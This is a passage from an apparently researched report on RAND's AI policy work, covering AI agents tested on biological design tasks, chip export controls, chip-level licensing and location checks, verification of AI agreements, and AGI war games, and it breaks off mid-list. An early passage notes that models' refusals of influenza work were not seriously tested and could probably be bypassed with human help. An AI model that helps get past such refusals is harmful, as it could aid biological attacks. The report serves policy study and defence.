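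Four of the models refused every request involving influenza. They included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose success was therefore only with the harmless protein. Brady and his co-authors warn against treating the refusals as effective protection, because they had not seriously tried to bypass them and a person working with the agent could probably do so more easily than the agent alone.

Brady's experiment supports part of what Nevo said, since an AI agent's design became a working biological product. But the agents used a simulated machine instead of a cloud laboratory, people appear to have done the physical work, and the product was benign. RAND may have good security reasons for withholding results that go further. Until it releases some version of them, outsiders can't check Nevo's statement, though it is informed testimony from the head of the center that did the tests.

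His colleague Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, was more reassuring a month later. She said AI's biological abilities were advancing very fast but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Both statements can be true, because models can get closer to a threshold without reaching it, but they would probably give an official quite different impressions of how urgent the problem is.

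### Defenses against a biological attack

RAND researchers think biology currently favors attackers, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of their study of offense and defense. Defenders' main advantage is that they have more money and equipment and can work openly, while attackers have to hide. Cheaper biotechnology and better AI could reduce that advantage.

On 14 and 15 January 2026, RAND and Helena, an organization that backs projects on global problems, brought 22 people to Washington to look for countermeasures. They included AI researchers, biotechnology executives and biosecurity experts. Working in small teams, they proposed measures for different points on the path from an AI model to an attack, and noted what each would depend on and how it might fail. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and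 colleagues, 2026) summarizes the proposals and includes preliminary plans for carrying them out.

In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) selected seven strategies by feasibility and impact. Some target AI, such as filters on the inputs and outputs of biological design tools. Others would be useful even without AI, including better disease surveillance and better enforcement of existing rules on materials and equipment.

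Guerra's team published a broader plan in August, with nine measures meant to restrict dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. The most contentious part concerns biological data. Drug companies already keep much of theirs private, but universities and research institutes publish theirs freely, which speeds up work on diseases. Guerra told Axios that she wants large public projects to produce more data for medicine, with tiered access so that only legitimate scientists can use the data most open to misuse. Someone would have to decide who counts as legitimate, and a slow or cautious process could shut out scientists at lesser-known institutions.

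If prevention fails, people will need physical protection before a vaccine is ready. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, RAND researchers prioritized workers who keep hospitals, water, transport and electricity running, because the failure of one service can cause others to fail. They also recommended a detection network that isn't limited to pathogens chosen in advance. Such a network matters most for a disease that spreads before anyone has symptoms, because even a large stock of respirators would do little good if nobody knew when to start wearing them.

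Guerra's report treats this kind of preparation as deterrence, because an attacker who expects little effect has less reason to try. The argument is stronger for a state or a group with political aims than for a doomsday cult, which might attack even if its chances were poor.

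## Chip export controls, computing power and China

Specialist biological tools can run on modest hardware, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. RAND researchers have therefore studied whether the United States can slow China's progress, and keep some actors from gaining dangerous abilities, by controlling who gets these chips. The main instrument is export controls, which since October 2022 have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

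### Why governments can act on compute

The basic argument is older than most of RAND's work on the subject. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is a better point of intervention than data or algorithms. Lennart Heim later became a leading RAND analyst of chip policy. Data and algorithms can be copied easily, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and a large cluster is hard to hide. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. A government with influence over these companies can affect supply everywhere.

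Much of the analysis is arithmetic. The total operations in a training run equal the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of the run. Take 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips:

1. One H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.
2. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 percent of their top speed, each performs about 396 trillion operations per second.
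3. Together, 50,000 chips perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.
4. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run totals about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

To set a threshold, a regulator starts with the size of a computing run and calculates how many chips it would need. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, would take about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, or half as many for 180 days.

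Export rules use a simpler measure called total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16), so a limit of 790 million TPP allows about 50,000 of them. Officials can check TPP at the point of sale, but not how long or how well the buyer will run the chips. A fixed limit also becomes less restrictive each year as better algorithms let the same chips do more.

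### The diffusion framework and its repeal

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration extended chip controls to most of the world through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the United States and 18 close allies, with almost unrestricted access.
- **Tier 2:** most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, with caps on the chips they could import.
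- **Tier 3:** China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, which remained largely cut off.

Each Tier 2 country could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). A country could import up to twice as much if it aligned its export rules with those of the US, but it could not move into Tier 1. Cloud companies from Tier 1 could build in Tier 2 countries without counting toward the national caps if the US government approved their security.

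Those companies had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any single Tier 2 country, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. An approved company from a Tier 2 country could buy the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027.

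Heim's paper for RAND, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, appeared on 14 January, shortly after the rule. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, Heim saw the framework as an attempt to reconcile three aims: keeping the lead in AI, managing security risks, and spreading the technology's benefits. The framework relied on compute, which Heim called a "strategic leverage point". Countries that wanted large data centers would have a reason to accept American security rules, and American and allied cloud companies would run much of the world's AI. The paper is a perspective, more useful as an account of the rule's logic than as evidence that the rule would have worked.

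CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* says officials imposed the caps because they couldn't police every buyer and wanted fewer spare chips that might end up in China. This makes sense as a response to smuggling, but it also restricted countries that had done nothing wrong, and some of them could turn to other suppliers.

The caps were never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The administration also warned that using some of Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US export law. Because the old rule had not been repealed, companies had to judge the legal risk for themselves. The law firm Pillsbury reported that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's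 auditors whether the press release announcing the change legally counted as a rule.

### Smuggling, rented chips and the rules in late 2026

Controls on chip sales can fail if a buyer in a permitted country passes the chips on to China, or if a Chinese company rents chips that stay abroad. Heim had studied rental in 2023, before joining RAND, in a paper with Janet Egan on identity checks for cloud customers. They saw it as a loophole but also as an opportunity, because a cloud provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while a government has little control over a chip once it has allowed the sale. Features in the chip that report its location could restore some of that control.

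The United States both loosened and tightened its export controls in 2026. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell China certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review, with conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen out unauthorized remote users. The volume condition limits China's share but not its total, since the seller can export more as its American sales grow.

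In May BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China still need a license to receive the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore couldn't import these chips without a license, but it could rent them from a local data center.

BIS closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The limit applies to one data center or several linked ones, and the rule also covers chips that a data center starts using this way after buying them. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand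 now need licenses as well, unless the customer is American. BIS also formally repealed most of the diffusion framework, including its control on exporting some model weights.

The new threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. With that many chips, the 50,000-chip run in the example above would take about 16 years instead of 90 days, so the rule is a serious obstacle to training a frontier model on rented chips. Smaller runs remain possible. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 similar chips would complete in about five months. A company could also stay under the threshold at each of several unconnected data centers, which would work better for answering users' questions than for training, because a single training run is difficult to split across sites. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese developers to train at home and serve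 customers from abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or cut the service. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable, so companies may challenge them. The rule is an interim final rule (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is already in force, but the public can comment until 19 January and BIS may still revise it.

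Enforcement is the weaker part of the system. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, that would be about a million H100s, some 20 times what the diffusion framework would have allowed a typical Tier 2 country. The actual number is probably lower because newer chips use more power, and estimates of hidden trade can be very inaccurate. But even a fraction of that number would support several large training runs. House Democrats are seeking records on officials' handling of a suspected diversion case involving Megaspeed, a company under investigation in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

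### What DeepSeek did and did not show

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 led many commentators to conclude that the controls had failed. Heim disagreed in a RAND commentary, *The Rise of DeepSeek*. The company had trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same computing speed but slower links between chips, which Nvidia had designed to fall just outside the first American limits. DeepSeek could buy H800s legally until BIS restricted them in October 2023. Its models are therefore evidence that the first threshold was badly drawn, but they provide little evidence about the later controls, which would take time to have an effect because chips already in China keep working for years.

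Heim also pointed out that more efficient training methods help every company. A company with ten times as many chips can adopt them too and still train a larger model or run more experiments. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim and the historian Chris Miller discussed models that reason at length before answering. These models use much more compute for each answer, so a shortage of chips limits how many customers a company can serve as well as what it can train.

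This defense is sound for V3 but less convincing for the policy as a whole, because each version of the controls has left gaps that BIS has usually closed after Chinese companies had time to use them. The H800 was available for about seven months, and Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad for about four years.

In another commentary, from May 2025, Heim expected Chinese models to keep closing the gap and argued that the real American advantage was in total computing power. His forecast has held up well. In May 2023 the best American models led by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks, according to Stanford's annual AI Index as reported by The Next Web (2026). By March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on a popular ranking based on users' preferences, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. As such scores are usually interpreted, users would prefer the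 American model in about 56 percent of direct comparisons. Heim's claim about computing power is harder to judge because Chinese developers have found ways to reach users without supplying all the compute themselves.

### The case against the controls

Critics argue that the controls give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, speakers discuss the incentive for Chinese policymakers to pursue self-reliance more aggressively. China had this goal long before 2022, so the controls can't have created it, but they may have changed the behavior of private Chinese companies. Those companies generally preferred Nvidia's chips, and a company that can't buy them becomes a Huawei customer, giving Huawei revenue it can use to improve its products.

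The restrictions on chipmaking machines are meant to slow China's progress in making its own chips. In the long term, their success matters more than the limits on chips, because a country that can make enough good chips no longer depends on American permission. People who expect decisive advances in AI within a few years will value even a short delay, while those who expect AI to spread gradually over decades will worry more about creating a permanent competitor.

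The controls cost American companies money as well. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion in 2025 after the government began requiring licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled in about the first two weeks of the November rule. Some of that business may go ahead once companies get licenses, and other customers will buy some of the chips while demand is high.

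RAND has published some of this criticism itself. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends a "recalibration of export controls" and more support for open American models, to limit the influence China could gain if other countries build on Chinese technology.

*Full Stack* (2025), a RAND perspective by Kyle Chan and four others, describes China's state support for every layer of AI, from chips and data centers to models and applications. It predicts that this support will speed up China's progress and identifies access to advanced chips as a bottleneck. Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence. He calls this a "full-stack approach" (Chan 2026). If Chan is right,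 controls designed to stop China from training the most powerful model target something that matters less to Beijing than Washington assumes. But using AI across a large economy also takes many chips, so the controls could still slow that effort.

### A comparison of 1,181 AI developers

Most claims about the American and Chinese AI industries are based on a few famous companies and on government plans. RAND's *AI Development in the United States and China*, published on 17 August 2026, tried to test two of these claims: that American companies rely too heavily on one design, the transformer, and that China leads in "embodied" AI, which controls robots, vehicles and other machines. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reprints the opening of the report.

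The team collected 26,629 candidates from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI companies. It kept for-profit companies that develop their own models, 743 based in the United States and 438 in China. A language model did most of the screening and then searched for information about each firm. Companies were excluded if the model's reasons for including them contained hedges such as "possibly", according to Huxiu's *兰德报告揭秘中美AI产业* (2026), one of two Chinese digests of the report.

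| Share of developers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Build foundation models (large general models others can adapt) | 19% | 19% |
| Use transformers | 28% | 27% |
| Have released open-weight models | 15% | 17% |
| Sell software only | 61% | 26% |
| Work on humanoid robots | 2% | 12% |
| Work on autonomous driving | 7% | 14% |
| Serve manufacturing | 15% | 30% |
| Serve health care and life sciences | 28% | 17% |
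| Belong to a larger, diversified group | 28.8% | 56.6% |

The results support the claim about embodied AI. Nineteen percent of both American and Chinese firms use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, but American firms mostly use it to improve language models, while Chinese firms mostly use it to control machines.

The apparent similarity in how many American and Chinese firms use transformers is much less certain, because the team couldn't determine which design 56 percent of the American firms and 68 percent of the Chinese ones use. If the shares in the table are of all firms, as they appear to be, transformers account for about 64 percent of the American firms with a known design and 84 percent of the Chinese ones. Chinese firms would then be more concentrated on transformers, although firms that publish technical details may not be typical. The team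 relied mainly on English-language sources, and many Chinese developers belong to banks, utilities and state companies that disclose little. For the same reason, the gap in military ties, found for 30 percent of American developers but only 16.2 percent of Chinese ones, probably reflects differences in disclosure more than differences in actual ties.

People checked the automated work on only 25 randomly chosen firms. The team dropped variables on which people and the model often disagreed, and agreement on the rest was above 90 percent, according to Huxiu's *美智库* (2026). But in a sample this small, agreement on 23 of 25 firms is compatible with a true rate as low as about 75 percent. Errors of that size would not erase large gaps, such as the one in software-only firms, but they might erase differences of a few points. The dataset also counts a small robotics company and OpenAI equally,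 so it can show how common different kinds of work are but not which country is ahead.

The report's evidence on how much models are used is more directly relevant to chip controls. At the end of 2024, American models handled 85 to 90 percent of the traffic to the seven most-used models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models, and Chinese models handled almost none. By April 2026, the two countries' shares were about equal. Chinese models of similar measured ability often cost a quarter or a fifth as much. But OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price, and a separate RAND analysis of worldwide web traffic found that the Chinese share had risen only from 3 to 13 percent. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) observe in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* that most people use free versions and never directly encounter the difference in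 price.

The leading Chinese developers on OpenRouter publish their best models' weights, so cloud companies elsewhere can run those models on their own chips. This weakens Heim's argument that a shortage of compute will limit how widely Chinese AI spreads, but not the argument about training, because developers still need compute to train new models.

### Electricity for AI data centers

Chips are useful only where there is enough electricity to run them. In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), RAND's Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Heim projected how much power AI data centers would need worldwide if the supply of AI chips kept growing exponentially. They estimated 10 gigawatts of additional capacity in 2025, 68 gigawatts in total by 2027 and 327 gigawatts by 2030, according to a RAND newsletter in the Archive of Political Emails. A single training site might need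 1 gigawatt by 2028 and 8 gigawatts by 2030, about the output of eight nuclear reactors, as TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reported. Pilz, Mahmood and Heim warned that if the United States couldn't provide the power, companies might build abroad, where their chips and models would be harder to protect.

These figures extrapolate a trend, and they are high compared with other forecasts. The Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI estimated that AI's US power demand would grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 50 by 2030, according to RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). RAND's figure for 2030 is about six times as large. It covers global capacity rather than US demand, but that probably explains only part of the difference. It is too early to check the 2027 and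 2030 projections. If they prove too high, utilities that planned around them would build more than they need and pass the expense on to customers, a risk that Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) describes. Planning for too little demand would risk blackouts.

A second team at RAND, led by Ismael Arciniegas Rueda, studied power supply. *Expanding U.S. Net Available Power Capacity by 2030* (2025) draws on published research and discussions with experts to identify 66 barriers of four kinds: slow permits, costly and inefficient procedures for connecting to the grid, underused transmission lines, and too few supplementary sources of power. RAND estimates that removing them could make 92 to 297 gigawatts available by 2030. The proposed remedies include faster federal permits, equipment that lets existing lines carry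 more power, and non-diesel backup generators.

RAND's summary describes this as enough for the coming wave of AI demand, but that is true only under some combinations of its own numbers. If the United States hosted half of the projected 327 gigawatts, it would need about 164. The top of the range would cover that, but the bottom would fall more than 70 gigawatts short, before counting demand from factories, electric cars and other users of the grid. Reaching the top would also require regulators, utilities and grid operators, many of which answer to different governments, to act on nearly all the barriers within about five years.

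A large training site needs its power in one place, so the location of power supplies matters as well as the national total. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compares possible American sites and recommends reusing existing infrastructure, which could save years of waiting for a new grid connection.

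## Controls built into chips and the verification of agreements

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and others, examines ways to build controls into AI chips so that the US government would keep some influence over them after their sale abroad. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a chip feature that limits or reports the chip's use.

When the Commerce Department tightened its export controls in October 2023, it asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining exported chips to train powerful models. A chip with such a limit might be safe to sell more freely. Kulp and his co-authors proposed two designs, which they called offline licensing and the fixed set.

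### Offline licensing

With offline licensing, a chip needs a renewable license to run at full speed. A typical version would work like this:

1. The chip starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random number that it will use only once.
2. The owner sends the number to a licensing authority, which could be a government agency or the manufacturer. The owner can use any route, so the chip needs no internet connection.
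3. If the authority approves, it issues a license containing the number and an allowance of work, and signs it with a secret key.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored inside it. A forged license fails this check, and an old one contains the wrong number.
5. The chip runs until it has used up the allowance, then slows down or stops until it gets another license.

This would let the authority cut off a smuggled chip by declining to renew its license. A license for ninety days of work could be long enough to finish a large training run on smuggled chips. A one-week license would be too short for that, but a data center with 50,000 chips would then need about 2.6 million licenses a year. Software could issue them automatically, though a long outage at the authority would leave honest customers with idle machines.

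The chip needs a source of random numbers, protected storage for the key and the allowance, and a circuit that checks licenses and can restrict the main processor. Many AI chips already have some of these parts because they check that their own basic software is genuine. CNAS (2024) described a similar security module and thought that moderate protection against tampering could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Later chips could add stronger protection. A first version might therefore arrive fairly soon, but one that could resist years of tampering in a hostile state's laboratory needs new chip designs, which usually take several years to reach the market.

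Anyone who stole the authority's secret key could license every chip. A flaw in the checking circuit could affect an entire generation of chips and might be impossible to repair after sale. A front company could also deceive the authority, and chips already sold would have no lock.

### Fixed sets of chips

The fixed set lets a chip communicate quickly with a limited group of chips chosen in advance, often called a pod, but only slowly with anything outside it. Because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, the owner can't easily join pods into a large training cluster, but can still run finished models.

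Meta's largest Llama 3 model shows why this could work. It has 405 billion weights, so at two bytes per weight, the updates from one training step take up 810 gigabytes. If a pod could send only one gigabyte per second to the others, each exchange would take at least 13.5 minutes. A run with a million steps would spend about 26 years on communication. A user's question and the model's answer are usually just a few kilobytes, so they would pass almost instantly.

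But the pod can't be too small. Eight H100 chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, too little to hold that model at two bytes per weight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a limit of around a hundred chips may be effective against training, which typically uses thousands. It also suggests a physical switch that would open the fast connection briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours, so that the owner could load a new model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which Kulp co-wrote, describes an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total speed of their connections, which would be more flexible than fixed pods.

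A data center could limit the speed of its cables and switches today, although inspectors would have to make sure that nobody replaced them. A limit inside the chip would be harder to remove, but it would have to wait for a new generation of chips. Engineers have hardly examined most of the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals rely on, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which classifies 20 of them.

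By then it may be much less useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites research from Google DeepMind on training that needs about a hundredth of the usual communication between chips. In the Llama example, that would reduce 26 years to about three months. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because much of its computing goes into generating answers, which separate pods can do with little contact. Offline licensing is therefore the more durable of RAND's two designs, though it gives far more power to whoever issues the licenses.

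### Locating a chip by signal delay

Another mechanism estimates where a chip is without limiting what it does. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own secret key, and the server times the reply.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers. Light is about a third slower in optical fiber, so the practical limit is nearer 1,000 kilometers.

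Suppose the server is in Singapore, almost 2,000 kilometers from the island of Hainan in southern China. A 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers, so it can't be in Hainan. A 20-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometers, so it could be in Hainan or just across the border in Malaysia on a slow network. Each millisecond of processing or congestion adds 150 kilometers of uncertainty. The method therefore needs many servers, and it works poorly near borders.

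Verifying a chip's location also depends on the key staying inside the chip, since another device with a copy could respond in its place. Knowing where a chip is does not show who is using it, and the user may be in China, renting it remotely.

The method still has a practical advantage over checks on buyers, which a smuggler can evade by setting up a new shell company. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, says that setting up such a company online can take hours or days and cost a few thousand dollars. A location check applies to the chip, whoever owns it on paper. Honest owners could also use the check as evidence that they had not diverted their chips.

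### Six ways to verify an agreement

Governments might also want to check each other's AI projects under an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, examined how they could do this without exposing commercial or military secrets. It drew on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. Three of its five authors, including Kulp and Lennart Heim, worked at RAND.

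They considered rules on large projects, which use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and concluded that inspectors would need to confirm four things:

- The models and outputs that a state declares came from the process it describes.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the required properties, such as an acceptable result on a safety test.
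- The declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centers.
- Nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips.

A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these points. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations on three points but only 20 percent on the fourth, a state that knew this would have an 80 percent chance of avoiding detection.

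Baker and his colleagues therefore propose six "layers", each a set of methods that could cover all four points.

| Layer | What it could detect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Differences between what a chip ran and what its owner declared | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
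| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain | Inspectors probably need their own trusted computers, and must make and install the sensors |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations that employees know about | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people lie convincingly |
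| National intelligence | Secret sites and projects | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Inspectors would rerun samples of a declared training job on a trusted cluster to see whether the results matched. They would also use sensors to estimate from power use how much computing the whole site had done. If the declared jobs accounted for only 70 percent of it, the state would have to explain the other 30 percent.

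If the six layers worked independently and each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it more than 98 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems optimistic. A state that gave a secret project to a small, loyal team would weaken the whistleblower programs, the interviews and perhaps the intelligence work. The technical layers could also share a weakness if one country made both the chips and the devices that monitor them.

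Most of the missing research concerns the technical layers. Inspectors can't yet reliably confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. They would also need openly vetted designs for tamper protection and for ensuring that a chip starts only approved software, and leading chipmakers would have to adopt those designs. For network taps, someone has to build suitable devices and find a way to tell from the traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared work. For sensors, researchers need better estimates of how much power a given job should use, and tests that catch data or code made to fool a partial rerun.

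Baker and his colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until this work has made substantial progress. They recommend more funding, pilot programs and red teams. Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and red-teaming, a small sum for a field that may have to produce new hardware and test it against the most capable states.

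*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study from Oxford, is more optimistic, concluding that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware, even under pessimistic assumptions. Much of the difference probably arises because the Oxford study looked at several specific agreements, while RAND's team wanted a system that could check almost any rule about a model, its data or its code. Governments that need an agreement soon would therefore do better to choose a narrow rule they can already check.

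Even perfect verification would show only that a state had followed the rule. RAND's team acknowledges that the rule might not make anyone safer, and that some dangerous uses of AI may be too small for most of these methods to detect.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that these mechanisms would burden American chipmakers and help their competitors. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that chip rules don't belong in the annual defense bill and would harm the industry. Baker and his colleagues reply that verification could replace bans on whole countries, which would let companies sell more. CNAS (2024) similarly proposed exempting chips with approved security features from new restrictions. This answer works only if the government relaxes its rules in return, because a law that added tracking and kept the bans would burden companies without letting them sell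 more.

Privacy is a much stronger objection to systems that record which models, data and code a chip has run than to a location check, which reveals little about a customer's work. RAND's team would limit these recording systems to large computing projects and let inspectors confirm a claim without seeing the confidential information behind it, though much of the technology for this still needs work.

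New controls can also create security vulnerabilities. A foreign intelligence service that took over a licensing system could disable an ally's data centers. Offline licensing reduces this danger because nobody can send a shutdown command to a disconnected chip, but the licensing authority could still stop every chip by refusing to issue licenses. Baker and his colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also note that some of the security features are already common because they protect customers, so making a chip controllable doesn't always mean making it less secure.

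Foreign customers may not be reassured. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A buyer who fears that the US government could watch or disable a data center has a reason to choose another supplier, even if the feature is harmless. RAND's best answer is to let both sides examine the devices and designs. This approach suits a treaty between equals much better than an American law, under which other countries would have to trust the US government and a US company.

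### Congress and Nvidia in late 2026

The main bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to prevent chip smuggling. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to make it possible to check whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

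The definition covers software, hardware and physical measures, including periodic visits to the buyer's site, and lets the department choose among them. The law could therefore take effect without any change to the chips, and it would not require either of RAND's designs. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, rightly objects that a company could move chips before a scheduled inspection. The department could address this by visiting at random times.

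The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account. His account is plausible because a basic location check needs little more than a signed reply and a clock, but it is unclear whether such a check could withstand a capable smuggler.

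In July, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to the annual defense bill. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The effort gained momentum in November from the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time, giving lawmakers the last approval they needed to attach the three bills, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Another of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. As of 4 December, the final text was still to come and Congress had not voted on it.

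In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" based outside the United States to use the tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips. A new compliance chief will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*).

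The system covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays and server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small part of what Nvidia has sold. A smuggler has no reason to install the software, so Nvidia would have to notice which chips never send data and find out why. Nvidia has a commercial interest in its customers' growth, so an outside check on those missing chips would be more convincing than its own. But Fleet Intelligence shows that a chipmaker can begin tracking some existing products without new hardware, and the broad definition in the House committee's bill might allow the Commerce Department to accept such a tool.

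## War games and studies on artificial general intelligence

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI studies how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could affect national security and whether the US government would know how to respond. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, describes AGI as human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks. Much of the center's evidence comes from short war games in which officials and analysts face an imagined AI crisis.

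### Five problems that pull against each other

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a RAND perspective that sorts the dangers of AGI into five problems. A month later Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented the argument to a Senate subcommittee. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could replace a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. The five problems are:

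1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyber tool that disables an enemy's defenses and its means of striking back.
2. Systemic shifts in power. AGI might change the balance between countries more gradually, by altering how armies fight, how economies grow or how far citizens trust what they read.
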